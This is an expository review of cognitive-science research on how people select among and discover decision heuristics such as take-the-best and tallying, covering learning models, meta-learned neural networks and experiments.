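The heuristics a person can use to bet on a match between Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo depend on what she remembers about the players. If she recognises both, for example, she cannot use the recognition heuristic.

In *Cognitive niches* (2011), Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler built a theory of strategy selection on this observation. A strategy's cognitive niche is the set of situations in which a person can apply it. Lieder and Griffiths summarise the theory in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, writing that people need to choose only among the strategies that the situation allows, and that many situations allow few. Marewski (2010) had earlier explored the hypothesis that some niches do not overlap at all, in which case memory alone would determine the strategy.

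*The Cognitive Niches of Knowledge-Based Decision Strategies* extends the idea to strategies that require facts about the objects. The researchers counted how often objects and facts appear on the internet, separately and together. From these counts they predicted how likely people are to recall a fact about an object, and how quickly. They could then simulate where each strategy would be usable. For example, if people write a lot about the football teams of large cities and little about those of small ones, take-the-best will be usable mainly for pairs of large cities.

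Often, though, people remember enough to use any of several strategies. A tennis fan who remembers both players' rankings and past results could use take-the-best, tallying or the weighted additive strategy, or ignore what she remembers and go by fluency. Memory also doesn't limit which strategies she can use when all the facts are on a screen in front of her, as in most experiments on strategy selection.

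### Learning from payoffs

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn which strategy to use from the payoffs it brings. In their strategy selection learning theory, each strategy $i$ has an expectancy $q_t(i)$ on trial $t$, and the probability that a person uses it is its share of the total:

$$p_t(i) = \frac{q_t(i)}{\sum_j q_t(j)}.$$

After each decision, she adds the payoff $r_t$ to the expectancy of the strategy she used and leaves the others alone:

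$$q_{t+1}(i) = q_t(i) + r_t.$$

The expectancies have to start somewhere. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, sets them at

$$q_1(i) = r_{\text{correct}} \times w \times \beta_i,$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the payoff for a correct answer and $\beta_i$ is the person's initial preference for the strategy. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with knowledge validity.) The preferences add up to 1, and $w$ determines how much they count against later experience.

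Suppose a person wins 10 cents for each correct answer and loses 10 cents for each wrong one. Her $w$ is 4, and her initial preferences are .4 for take-the-best and .6 for the weighted additive strategy. Her initial expectancies are then 10 × 4 × .4 = 16 for take-the-best and 10 × 4 × .6 = 24 for the weighted additive strategy.

| Trial | Expectancy of take-the-best | Expectancy of weighted additive | Chance of using take-the-best | What happens |
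|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 24 | .40 | uses weighted additive, wrong |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | .53 | uses take-the-best, right |
| 3 | 26 | 14 | .65 | uses take-the-best, right |
| 4 | 36 | 14 | .72 | |

After three trials, a mild preference for weighing everything has become a clear preference for take-the-best. With a $w$ of 40, the same trials would have raised the chance of using take-the-best only from .40 to .44.

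The theory also allows for mistakes in applying a strategy. If she departs from her strategy's answer 5% of the time, and trial 4 compares Essen with Bremen, she picks Essen with probability .72 × .95 + .28 × .05, or about .70.

A researcher can see that a person picked Essen but not how she decided. Rieskamp credits whichever of the two strategies predicted her choice. If both did, he divides the credit according to how likely she was to use each. He warns that describing people as selecting strategies is always an interpretation of how well those strategies predict their behaviour.

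### Do people move towards the strategy that pays?

In Rieskamp and Otto's first experiment, participants chose between two investments 168 times. They saw six yes-or-no cues, knew how valid each was, and learned after every choice whether they had been right. The feedback rewarded take-the-best for 20 people and the weighted additive strategy for another 20. Each group's choices gradually matched the rewarded strategy more often. Across three experiments, Rieskamp and Otto's theory predicted people's choices with an average probability of .74 to .79, compared with .50 for guessing between two options and .33 for guessing in the one experiment that had three.

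People in such studies often begin by weighing all the cues, even when this is plainly a bad idea. Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks asked 24 people which of two shares would be more profitable, and paid them 7 pence for each correct answer. Each of the six cues cost a penny to look up, so buying them all left a profit of at most one penny, while guessing without looking would earn 3.5 pence on average. A person who compared costs and benefits in advance would have chosen a frugal strategy. Yet when Rieskamp reanalysed all 180 choices, the weighted additive strategy predicted the early ones better than take-the-best, which became the better predictor only later. He estimated that 14 of the 24 people had initially preferred to weigh the cues.

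Some of this apparent strategy learning may have been learning about the cues. Newell and his colleagues didn't tell participants the cues' validities, and revealed their order only after 60 trials and again after 120. Someone who used take-the-best from the start, but with the wrong cue order, would often have made choices that take-the-best with the right order doesn't predict. Rieskamp found the strongest shift towards take-the-best after the first 60 trials, once people knew the order. Rieskamp and Otto's first experiment is better evidence about strategy learning, because its participants knew the validities throughout.

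The theory also explains why people can be slow to change strategies. Its expectancies are totals rather than averages, so a strategy that has succeeded many times builds up a much higher expectancy than the others. If the person in the example used take-the-best successfully until its expectancy reached 800, she would try the weighted additive strategy less than 2% of the time, and would have little chance to notice if it had become the better one.

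Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer tested this kind of change. Their participants made 80 choices among three shares, and for half the participants the environment then changed so that a different strategy paid best. In Rieskamp's reanalysis, 79% of those who began where take-the-best paid best used it in the first half. Of those who then moved to an environment where weighing the cues paid best, only 27% switched. In the opposite order, 65% switched to take-the-best, although Bröder and Schiffer, who considered more strategies, had found no such switch.

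Bröder and Schiffer thought that people deliberate when a task is new and then follow a routine. Rieskamp argues that a single learning process is enough, because people's choices shifted gradually in both halves of the experiment. But his theory predicts that people adapt more slowly than the participants did. In a simulation, the weighted additive strategy became the more likely one to be used only about 100 choices after the point where the experiment ended. A plausible reason is that the totals the theory keeps for each strategy never fade, and Rieskamp considers adding forgetting to the theory.

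### Settling on one strategy or mixing two

In *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013) tested whether people who learn which strategy works end up using only that one. They analyzed the last 48 choices from Rieskamp and Otto's experiment, made after most of the learning was over. For each participant, they compared a single strategy with a mixture in which the person sometimes uses take-the-best and sometimes the weighted additive strategy.

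A mixture can fit almost any set of choices at least as well as a single strategy can, so a fair comparison has to penalise its flexibility. Scheibehenne and colleagues used the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the observed choices are under one model than the other. They averaged each model's predictions over all possible values of its unknown quantities. This penalises a flexible mixture because it spreads its probability over many possible sets of choices, leaving little for the set that was observed. For a participant who always followed the rewarded strategy, the Bayes factor would be 25 in favour of that strategy alone.

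In the group whose feedback had rewarded take-the-best, the mixture described 16 of the 20 people better than take-the-best alone did. In the group whose feedback had rewarded the weighted additive strategy, that strategy alone described 14 of the 20 better than the mixture did. On average, the first group used take-the-best an estimated 71% of the time and the second group 10%.

A mixture of strategies is consistent with strategy selection learning, since the person in the worked example still has a 28% chance of weighing the cues on the fourth trial. But it counts against the idea that people simply find the right strategy and stick to it. The difference between the groups also fits poorly with the view that people use heuristics mainly to save effort. Take-the-best was both easier and more profitable for the first group, yet most of them apparently still weighed all the cues some of the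 time.

### Predicting how well a strategy will do

A person who learns only one number for each strategy can discover which works best on average, but not which suits the pair she is judging. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to predict each strategy's accuracy and running time from features of the problem. They then favour the strategy with the highest expected reward after a deduction for the time it takes. This is the same trade-off as in resource rationality, but the person makes it separately for each problem, using learned estimates.

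For paired comparisons, Lieder and Griffiths chose three features: how valid the best distinguishing cue is, how much more valid the best cue for one object is than the best cue for the other, and how many more cues favour one object than the other. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents, each second spent deciding costs 0.1 cents, take-the-best takes two seconds and the weighted additive strategy takes eight. The accuracies below are invented.

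| Pair | Take-the-best | Weighted additive |
|---|---|---|
| One excellent cue against a few weak ones | 90% right: 9.0 − 0.2 = 8.8 cents | 91% right: 9.1 − 0.8 = 8.3 cents |
| One good cue against several nearly as good | 60% right: 6.0 − 0.2 = 5.8 cents | 75% right: 7.5 − 0.8 = 6.7 cents |

She should use take-the-best for the first pair and weigh the cues for the second, even if she sees one pair right after the other. She also needs to keep trying strategies she knows little about. In the model, she draws a random value for each strategy from the range she considers plausible and uses the strategy with the higher draw, so she will sometimes use one whose value is very uncertain.

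This model fits Rieskamp and Otto's results about as well as the older theory, so Lieder and Griffiths, in *When to use which heuristic*, looked for a case where the two make different predictions. They asked 120 people to act as bankers and decide 30 times which of two companies should get a loan. Participants saw each company's ratings on six criteria and knew how valid each criterion was. Take-the-best and the weighted additive strategy gave opposite answers on every trial, and each was right half the time. Participants would therefore get 50% if they stuck to one strategy, switched at random, or learned only the average success of each.

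Participants were right 64.6% of the time, far above chance. This result is strong evidence against the older theory as a complete account of how people handle such a task. It is weaker evidence that people had learned to match strategies to problems, because their accuracy did not detectably improve over the 30 trials. They may have already had the skill, or they may have used a single better strategy throughout, a possibility Lieder and Griffiths mention. Since the feedback followed the validities of the criteria, someone who combined the criteria roughly as Bayes's rule requires could have done well on both kinds of trial without switching strategies.

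An experiment on sorting avoids this last problem, because the researchers could see which strategy people used. Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues, in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, taught 100 people two step-by-step methods for sorting numbers. Cocktail sort was quicker for lists that were short or already nearly in order, and merge sort was quicker for long lists in nearly reverse order. After 11 practice lists, participants chose a method for new ones. The researchers had picked a design for which their model predicted that most people would choose well, while three earlier theories predicted that people would fail to learn when each method was better. People quickly learned to choose well, which is good evidence that they can learn to match a method to a problem's features. But following instructions to sort numbers is quite different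 from judging which city is larger, and people may have reasoned explicitly about the lists in a way they don't when they choose a heuristic.

### Choosing without feedback

People can also change strategy without feedback on their performance. In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had participants choose among four gambles, each with the same four possible outcomes but different payoffs. Participants had to click to see each payoff or probability. Someone who calculates expected values spends about a quarter of her time on the payoffs for the most probable outcome, while someone using a strategy like take-the-best may look at little else.

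Participants focused more on the most probable outcome when it was much more likely than the others, and also when they had only 15 seconds. They did this even though different kinds of problems came in random order and they got no feedback. Anja Dieckmann and Rieskamp likewise reported in 2007 that people rely more on simple strategies when the cues largely repeat one another, so that later cues add little, and that they can do this without feedback.

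Payoffs during the experiment cannot explain these adjustments. People may bring knowledge from earlier tasks, as Lieder and Griffiths suppose, or see directly that a strategy won't finish in 15 seconds. Strategy selection learning can represent earlier experience as initial preferences, but those preferences are fixed for the whole task, so they can't explain why someone treats one gamble differently from the next.

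### Children and older adults

It would be natural to expect children to start with simple heuristics and learn to weigh several cues later. On one well-known task they roughly do. The child sees a balance with weights at different distances from the pivot and predicts which side will go down. The psychologist Robert Siegler described four rules that children use:

- **Rule 1** compares only the number of weights.
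- **Rule 2** compares the weights and considers distance only if they are equal, much as take-the-best moves to the next cue.
- **Rule 3** considers both but doesn't combine them properly, so the child often guesses.
- **Rule 4** multiplies weight by distance, which gives the right answer.

Scheibehenne and colleagues reanalysed answers to 25 such problems from 805 children and adolescents aged 5 to 19. Rule 1 became less common with age, Rule 3 was most common at about 12, and Rule 4 became more common after 13. A mixture of Rules 3 and 4 fitted many teenagers' answers better than either rule alone, which suggests that they kept using Rule 3 for a while after learning Rule 4. However, each child was tested at only one age, so the data can't show how any one child changed.

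Ignoring information on purpose seems to be harder for children. In 2011 Rui Mata, Bettina von Helversen and Rieskamp had children and adults learn in environments that rewarded either a frugal strategy or one that used all the cues. Nine- and ten-year-olds had more trouble learning the frugal strategy, a difference that older children and adults did not show. The researchers think this is because younger children are less able to attend only to what matters. So a strategy with few steps isn't necessarily the easiest to carry out. A young child who uses Rule 1, however, may not have thought of distance, and so needs no effort to ignore it.

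Mata, Schooler and Rieskamp found in 2007 that older adults looked up less information than young adults, took longer to do so and used simpler strategies more often. Differences in fluid intelligence helped explain this. Both age groups still adjusted their strategies to the environment, so limited mental capacity seems to affect which strategies people favour without preventing them from learning when each one works well.

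### One adjustable process instead of a toolbox?

Some psychologists doubt that people switch between strategies. In 2004 Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins proposed that people use a single process, in which they check cues in order, add up the evidence and stop when one object is far enough ahead. In their account, only the size of the required lead changes.

The four cues for Essen and Bremen show how this could work. With weights of $\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$, the exposition cue puts Essen ahead by 2.31. The football cue cuts that lead to 0.41, the state capital cue puts Bremen ahead by 0.80, and the industrial belt cue cuts Bremen's lead to 0.56. A person who requires a lead of 0.2 stops at the first cue that distinguishes the cities, as in take-the-best, and answers Essen. If she requires a lead of 6, which she never reaches, she uses all four cues and answers Bremen. If she required a lead of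 2, she would stop after one cue for some pairs and check more cues for others. A researcher who considered only take-the-best and the weighted additive strategy might conclude that she was mixing them.

The objection has force because researchers can always add another strategy to the toolbox when no existing one fits someone's choices. Scheibehenne and colleagues call this strategy sprawl, and their Bayes factors are meant to prevent it. When they added tallying to the toolbox for Rieskamp and Otto's data, the smaller toolbox fitted most participants better. They also tested the toolbox against a rival single-process model, in which people judge new options by their resemblance to remembered ones. The toolbox did better for 16 of 20 people in one group and 19 of 20 in the other.

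That comparison favoured the toolbox because the experiment had rewarded exactly the two strategies it contained. It also left out Lee and Cummins's adjustable process, a more serious competitor because it can reproduce both strategies. Choices alone often can't distinguish the toolbox from the adjustable process. Data on when people stop looking can help, but they are also ambiguous. At the end of Newell's share experiment, a third of the participants always stopped at the first distinguishing cue, while the others did so 70% of the time. The others may have used two strategies, or they may have required a slightly larger lead before stopping.

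If people used a single process, they would still have to learn how much evidence to require, from payoffs or from features of the problem. But they would need to adjust only one number, rather than acquire several procedures and learn when to use each. This account works best for strategies that check the same cues in the same order. The sorting experiment is harder to describe this way, because cocktail sort and merge sort involve different steps.

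The toolbox theories also have to assume that people already have the heuristics they choose among. In strategy selection learning, a strategy with an expectancy of zero is never chosen, so it is never reinforced and its expectancy stays at zero. Lieder and Griffiths's model can estimate how well take-the-best will do on a new pair of cities, but only for someone who already knows how to use it.

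## How new heuristics could be discovered

A theory of discovery has to explain how a person gets from something more basic than a ready-made strategy to a heuristic such as take-the-best. Researchers have tried several starting points, including the connections of a neural network, single acts of looking up a fact, and the commands of a small programming language.

The fullest attempt to explain how people discover and select heuristics for paired comparisons is bounded meta-learned inference, proposed by Binz, Gershman and colleagues in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*. Meta-learning means learning, over many tasks, a procedure for learning new tasks quickly. "Bounded" means that there is a limit on how complicated the procedure can be.

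### A network that learns how to learn

Each task consists of ten pairs of objects. A person sees four numerical cues for both objects, says which one she expects to have the higher criterion value, and then finds out whether she was right. The importance of each cue stays the same for all ten pairs and changes when a new task begins. If $x$ lists the differences between objects A and B on the four cues, and $w$ lists the weights of the cues, the probability that A has the higher value is

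$$P(A > B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and $\Phi$ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns any score into a probability, with a score of zero becoming .5.

The person doesn't know the weights. An ideal Bayesian would start with a prior for them and revise it after every answer. Binz and colleagues instead train a recurrent neural network, whose internal state carries forward information from earlier inputs. After each pair, the network takes in the cue differences and the right answer, updates its state, and produces a new estimate of the weights, including how uncertain that estimate is. It uses this estimate to predict the next answer.

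At first the connections in the network have random strengths, so its estimates are worthless. Training runs for a million steps with 32 tasks each, and adjusts the connections to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$E\Big[-\sum_t \log p(c_t)\Big] + \beta \times \text{description length}.$$

The first part is prediction error, where $p(c_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the answer that turned out to be right. With natural logarithms, a probability of .9 adds 0.11 to the error and a probability of .1 adds 2.3. The second part measures roughly how many bits it would take to store the network's connections. The factor β sets the weight given to each bit and is unrelated to knowledge validity. When β is zero, complexity carries no penalty, and the network comes close to Bayesian inference. When β is higher, training removes connections that improve the predictions only a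 little.

After training, the network's connections stay fixed, and it learns about a new task only through changes in its internal state. Simon, and later Gigerenzer and Todd, objected that finding the best strategy itself takes too much computation. Binz and colleagues can answer that in their model this search happens beforehand, over millions of tasks, so a person who faces a new pair of objects only has to run the trained network.

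### What the network learns

Binz and colleagues trained networks in three environments. They drew the cue weights from a bell curve centred on zero, so by default a high value on a cue could count for or against an object. In the first environment, the cues came in order of importance, but the network had to learn whether each one counted for or against an object. In the second, every cue counted in an object's favour, but the order of importance was unknown. In the third, both the order and the directions were unknown.

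To see which strategy a network had learned, they calculated the Gini coefficient of its estimated weights, a measure that economists use for inequality of income. Ignoring the signs of the weights, the coefficient for $d$ cues is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |w_i - w_j|}{2d\sum_i w_i}.$$

Equal weights, as in tallying, give 0. With four cues, the maximum is .75, reached when one cue has all the weight. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give .25.

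| What the network could exploit | Gini coefficients with β = .01 | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the cues | close to the maximum | decide by the most important cue |
| Directions of the cues | close to zero | tallying |
| Neither | spread over the whole range | weighted sums |

The single-cue rule in the first row is nearly the same as take-the-best, because two objects almost never tie on a numerical cue. (Tallying here means adding up the cue values without weights.)

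These results make sense. If the cues are uncorrelated, the cue with the largest of four weights drawn this way accounts on average for about 60% of the predictable variation between objects. A network that can identify this cue needs to learn only its direction, and using the other three as well takes more connections for a smaller gain. If every cue counts in an object's favour, adding them up gives a decent answer before the network gets any feedback. If neither condition holds, a cue picked at random may be weak, and an unweighted sum may mix cues that point in opposite directions.

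Networks with β set to zero leaned towards the same heuristics in the first few pairs of a task, but moved to weighted sums as they saw more answers. Binz and colleagues conclude that justifying the heuristics requires limited resources as well as adaptation to the environment. This supports the view that heuristics are approximations, at least in these environments. However, the limited resource is space to store the procedure rather than time to carry it out, since a network that tallies still reads all the cues.

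### Four experiments with alien athletes

To test the predictions, Binz and colleagues asked students at the University of Marburg which of two aliens would win a sports competition on an unknown planet. Each alien had a few numerical attributes with no familiar meaning, so students could not draw on what they knew about real cues. They judged ten pairs in each of 30 tasks and learned the right answer after every choice. In the main experiments, anyone who got more than two thirds right had a chance to win a 10-euro voucher.

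| What participants knew | Cues | People | Correct | Best-fitting account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 4 | 28 | 68% | single-cue rule for 23 |
| Directions | 4 | 24 | 74% | tallying for 24 |
| Neither | 2 | 27 | 72% | bounded meta-learned inference for 22 |
| Neither | 4 | 23 | 57% | bounded meta-learned inference for 9, tallying for 6 |

The first two rows are striking because studies that show people all the cues for free have rarely found that most people use heuristics. Binz and colleagues initially left their own model out of the comparison for these rows because it predicts almost the same choices as the heuristic. When they added it and pooled everyone's choices, it did better than the heuristic in both experiments.

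In the ranking experiment, the advantage came from 12 people who seemed to use more than one cue, which the model can reproduce with a lower β. In all three main experiments, people whose choices fitted a higher β also decided faster. These decision times are useful independent support because the researchers estimated β from choices alone.

In the directions experiment, the advantage came almost entirely from the first pair of each task. Participants did well on that pair because they already knew that high values were good. The researchers' version of tallying has to learn from feedback whether a high total counts for or against an alien, so it can only guess on the first pair. Someone who tallies in the ordinary way knows the directions and would have done well too.

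The Bayesian model in the comparison was also at a disadvantage because it ignored the cue ranking and directions that participants knew. A Bayesian who knew that every weight was positive would begin with roughly equal estimates, so her early answers would closely resemble tallying. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people make sensible use of information about cues, but they make people's departure from a full calculation look clearer than it was.

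The prediction for people who know neither the ranking nor the directions is harder to assess. In the first test, which used four cues, only 14 of the 23 participants did better than chance, and the group did not improve during a task. The version with two cues was easier, and most people combined both. It is still unclear whether people would also weigh four cues, because ten pairs gave them too little chance to learn the weights.

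Binz and Endres used an earlier version of the model to suggest that differences in β might explain differences between people. They trained networks to choose repeatedly between two options with unknown average rewards, and compared them with 44 people who had each played 20 such games. For 42 of the 44, networks with limited resources fitted much better than a rule that picks the option with the higher estimated reward. Some people resembled tightly restricted networks and others less restricted ones.

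### Did the participants discover anything?

In the three main alien experiments, people improved within each task but not from one task to the next, and their strategies did not change over the 30 tasks. Binz and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that the meta-learning had happened before the experiment.

The result fits that assumption and others equally well. Someone who had learned to tally at school would show the same flat performance. A student who hears that the first attribute is the best predictor could work out on the spot that she should look at it first. The experiments therefore test which strategy people use when they have certain information, but provide no direct evidence about how they acquired that strategy.

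Binz and colleagues use meta-learning as a tool for constructing procedures, and write that they are interested only in its outcome. They leave open whether people acquire such procedures through evolution, their own experience or both. They also trained a separate network for each environment, so the model did not have to identify which environment it was in. They suggest that a single network could do this if given a description of the environment at the start of each task.

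### Learning from tasks that a language model wrote

In any such model, what the network learns depends on its training tasks. Binz and colleagues made up their tasks. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, tried to make the tasks more like everyday problems by generating them with a large language model. The language model first generated what to predict and the cues to use, for example whether a food is healthy, based on its sodium, fat and protein. It then generated numbers for particular cases. For paired comparisons, the researchers collected about 7,000 tasks for each of the three conditions (ranking, directions, neither) and trained a network on each set, without penalizing complexity.

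Jagadish and colleagues then gave the trained networks the artificial tasks from the 2022 study. After ten pairs, the average Gini coefficients were .34 in the ranking condition, .07 in the directions condition and .18 with neither. They interpreted these as one-reason decisions, tallying and weighted sums, respectively, the pattern people had shown. If so, adaptation to the environment would be enough to produce heuristics, without any limit on resources.

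The figure for tallying supports this reading better than the figure for one-reason decisions does. By the formula above, weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1 have a coefficient of .33, and the three lesser cues together count as much as the first. A network with an average of .34 favours its best cue but still gives the others considerable weight. Ignoring them would give .75. This agrees with what Binz and colleagues found when they set β to zero. Some limit on resources therefore still seems necessary for the single-cue rule.

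The researchers had also asked the language model for attributes in order of importance in one condition and for attributes that all correlate positively with the criterion in another. The differences between conditions therefore resulted partly from these requests. The language model added details, such as how unequal the weights typically are.

Among people who knew neither the ranking nor the directions, the new model best explained an estimated 73% of participants with two cues and 63% with four. It was compared with a single-cue rule, tallying, an ordinary neural network and an unrestricted network trained on hand-made tasks. Realistic training tasks therefore seem to matter, but this comparison doesn't show whether limiting complexity would have improved the fit further. Jagadish and colleagues expect that adding cognitive limits could help. They also point out that human limits may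 already have shaped the tasks, since people wrote the texts the language model learned from.

### Building heuristics from single look-ups

Researchers have to infer a trained network's strategy from its weights, but other methods start from steps that are easier to interpret. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, treat a heuristic as a sequence of small decisions about what to look at next and when to stop. They used a version of Payne, Bettman and Johnson's gambling task, with six gambles and four possible outcomes. Participants saw each outcome's probability, and in most conditions they paid for every click that revealed a payoff.

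A simplified example shows how a heuristic can emerge from such decisions. Suppose there are only two outcomes, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Every payoff is equally likely to be 0 or 100 points, and each click deducts 10 points. Before looking at any payoffs, a player expects 50 points from each gamble.

1. She clicks on what the first gamble pays in the likely outcome. If she sees 100, the gamble is now worth .8 × 100 + .2 × 50 = 90 points. If she sees 0, she can take another gamble and expect 50. On average she will end up with 70 points rather than 50, so the click is worth its price.
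2. Clicking on a payoff for the unlikely outcome would have raised her expectation only from 50 to 55, so that click would not have been worth it.
3. If she saw 100, she stops. No gamble can be worth more than 100 points, so she could gain at most 10, and even one more click would cost that much.
4. If she saw 0, she repeats the first step with another gamble, as long as at least two remain that she hasn't looked at.

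The player compares gambles on the most probable outcome only, as in take-the-best, and accepts the first that is good enough, as in satisficing. Krueger and colleagues found this combination automatically, using an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible click. They ran it in 50 environments that differed in the stakes, in how unequal the probabilities were and in the price of a click, then grouped the resulting click sequences. Of the four groups, one matched take-the-best and one matched the weighted additive strategy. The other two matched no heuristic that psychologists had described. One was the combination above, and the other starts the same way but then checks the second most probable outcome for the most promising gambles.

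The researchers tested 2,368 people, about 47 in each environment. People's clicks fell into the same four groups, plus a fifth in which they chose a gamble without looking at anything. Like the model, people used the most frugal new heuristic less when the stakes were higher and more when clicks were expensive. They used take-the-best more when one outcome was much more likely than the others. This is strong evidence that people use the two new heuristics, since the method found them by calculating what would be efficient.

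But people earned only 57% as many points as the model. They made nearly four fewer clicks than the model on average, and Krueger and colleagues attribute 63% of the gap to choosing the wrong strategy. More than half of that 63% came from trials in which people gambled blindly when they should have looked at something first. If people have a process that finds good heuristics, it works imperfectly. Krueger and colleagues leave how people discover heuristics to future research.

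The heuristics such a method can find also depend on the steps it starts with. In this task the steps are clicks, and the model combines whatever they reveal into an exact expected value, so it can discover which information to ignore but not a simpler way to combine the rest. Binz and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work in which Lieder and others built strategies from elementary computations. That approach finds one-reason heuristics easily but has difficulty finding tallying, whereas the Bayesian approach of Parpart and colleagues has the opposite difficulty.

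### Writing heuristics as programs

A programming language offers a much wider range of strategies. Correa, Griffiths and Daw, in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, think neural networks are unlikely models of how people or animals discover strategies, because training them takes so much data and computation. They search instead among short programs built from about two dozen kinds of command, such as adding, comparing two numbers, choosing between two alternatives and reading the last reward. Writing $V$ for the average total reward that a program earns and $k$ for the importance of reward, they look for programs with a high value of

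$$k\,V + \log(\text{prior probability of the program}).$$

Long programs have low prior probabilities, so the score again balances a program's success against its simplicity. The search makes random changes to a program, such as swapping a command or deleting a piece, and tends to keep those that raise its score.

The simplest task was to choose 20 times between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The search found one short program that stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss, a rule psychologists call win-stay, lose-shift. A somewhat longer program keeps a running score of wins and losses for the machines and earns much more. A third program counts only wins. It does badly if it always plays the machine with more wins, because it never leaves the first machine that pays. If it chooses with some randomness, it does slightly better than win-stay, lose-shift.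 Rats and mice also sometimes learn only from rewards, and people tend to learn more from good news than from bad.

The programs also suggest why people in an experiment by Robert Wilson and colleagues chose more randomly when they had six choices ahead of them than when they had only one, even though the best possible strategy never chooses at random. In one of the discovered programs, the totals for the two machines grow with every reward, which makes its choices less random. A large multiplier would make them less random from the start, but large numbers have a low prior probability. The program needs the large multiplier when it has only one choice to make, but with six, its choices become more consistent anyway, so a smaller multiplier is enough.

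This explanation is attractive because it derives odd behaviour from a penalty for complexity. The evidence for it is weaker than the click data, though, because Correa and colleagues compare the programs with general patterns from published experiments, and such patterns usually have more than one explanation. The tasks also involve learning from rewards rather than comparing objects by cues, so the search had no opportunity to find take-the-best or tallying. The search does show that a blind process can find recognisable heuristics when it starts from commands that are not themselves strategies.

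### Following people while they learn

None of these models tracks how an individual's strategy changes. In *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?*, He and Lieder (2023) tracked such changes in planning. In their task, people choose a route through a map and can pay to reveal the rewards at different places before they set off. It is better to look at the farthest places first in some versions and the nearest first in others. Over 35 trials, people in several versions moved towards the kind of planning that worked better in their version.

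He and Lieder describe a planning strategy by its weights on 56 features of a possible click, such as whether it lies on a path that already looks bad. They compared 86 models of how these weights might change, grouped into four families:

- **Gradient ascent.** After each trial, people shift their weights slightly in the direction that makes well-rewarded planning more likely.
- **Learning the value of each step.** People learn to predict how useful each click will be and then favour the useful ones.
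- **Habit.** People repeat the kinds of click they have made often, whether or not these paid off.
- **No learning.** The weights stay the same.

Suppose a person learns by gradient ascent and only one weight, $w$, matters. She looks at a distant place first with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, and her weight starts at 0, so $p$ is .5. She looks at a distant place first and earns a net 10 points. The rule adds the learning rate times the reward times $(1-p)$ to her weight. With a learning rate of .1, the weight rises by .1 × 10 × .5 = .5, which raises $p$ to .62. If she had lost 10 points, $p$ would have fallen to .38.

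Gradient ascent best explained the behavior of an estimated 41% of the 382 people, followed by models without learning (34%), learning the value of each step (20%) and habit (6%). Among the 224 people who visibly changed how they planned, gradient ascent best explained 47%, but models without learning still best explained a quarter. When He and Lieder simulated the best models, the models learned to plan far ahead, as people did, but used short-sighted planning less than people did where it worked well. Gradual adjustment therefore seems to be part of how people find strategies, but probably not all of it.

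Unlike strategy selection learning, gradual adjustment can also produce strategies that a person did not have at the start. Every possible click has some probability, so a person can by chance use a strategy she has never used before and then become more likely to repeat it. Someone who starts by weighing every cue could gradually move towards take-the-best by attending a little less to weaker cues each time this did no harm. Nobody has shown that take-the-best arises this way. The people in these experiments also received a score after every trial, and the researchers supplied the 56 features, so this kind of learning could not discover a strategy that depends on some other feature.

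### Is a good toolbox too hard to acquire?

Rich and colleagues' objection to evolutionary explanations of heuristics also applies to learning. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) and the later *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* argue that fitting even an adequate toolbox to an environment is intractable, whether by natural selection, individual learning or both. People might still have acquired a good toolbox, but in the general case this would have taken extraordinary luck.

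The difficulty comes from the number of possible heuristics. If a heuristic consists of an order for nine cues and a direction for each, there are 362,880 × 512, or about 186 million, possible heuristics. A toolbox with just two of them can take about 17 quadrillion forms, and each additional cue or heuristic multiplies that number. The count alone doesn't prove that the search is hard, since a clever method might skip most of the possibilities. But the proof of intractability implies that no method can make the search fast in every environment, unless P = NP.

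With three cues there are only 48 heuristics and 1,128 possible toolboxes of two heuristics, so a learner, or a population over many generations, could try them all. The search stays manageable if only a few cues matter, the toolbox is small, and a few simple signs are enough to tell when to use which heuristic. The environment can also make the search easier. For instance, when some order of the cues makes no errors, Schmitt and Martignon's method finds such an order quickly.

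This reply needs evidence that the world really is simple in these ways, and Jagadish and colleagues provide a little. They found that in both real data sets and generated categorization tasks, only a few cues contributed much and the categories mostly followed simple linear rules. But the people who compiled those data sets had already decided which facts were worth recording. A child trying to learn what goes with what has to pick the few useful cues out of everything she notices.

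The discovery models also avoid the problem by restricting it. The alien tasks have at most four cues, which always combine by addition, and He and Lieder's learners only adjust weights on features they already have. None of these methods guarantees the best strategy. Krueger and colleagues accept that perfect resource rationality is almost certainly out of reach for this reason, and that their algorithm only approximates it. A learner who improves her strategy in small steps may likewise get stuck with a mediocre one. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that people's heuristics must be the best available, but much weaker against the claim that people can find useful ones in limited areas of life.

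### Could these methods find the recognition heuristic?

None of the models in these studies derives the recognition heuristic. Jagadish and colleagues describe it as similar to the rules they modelled, because a person who uses it stops at the first cue that distinguishes the objects. But in their tasks, as in the alien experiments, both objects come with a value for every attribute. In the gambling task, participants can reveal any payoff for a fee. None of these tasks includes anything like an unfamiliar city, about which a person can recall nothing.

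A researcher could easily add recognition as a fifth cue, with the value 1 for a name the person knows and 0 for a name she doesn't. If recognition were the most valid cue and the training tasks always listed it first, a restricted network would probably learn to decide by recognition alone. If a program search included a command that checks whether a name is familiar, "choose the familiar one" would be among the shortest programs. Neither result would explain much about how the heuristic is discovered, because the researcher would have supplied the crucial idea that not having heard of something can itself be evidence.

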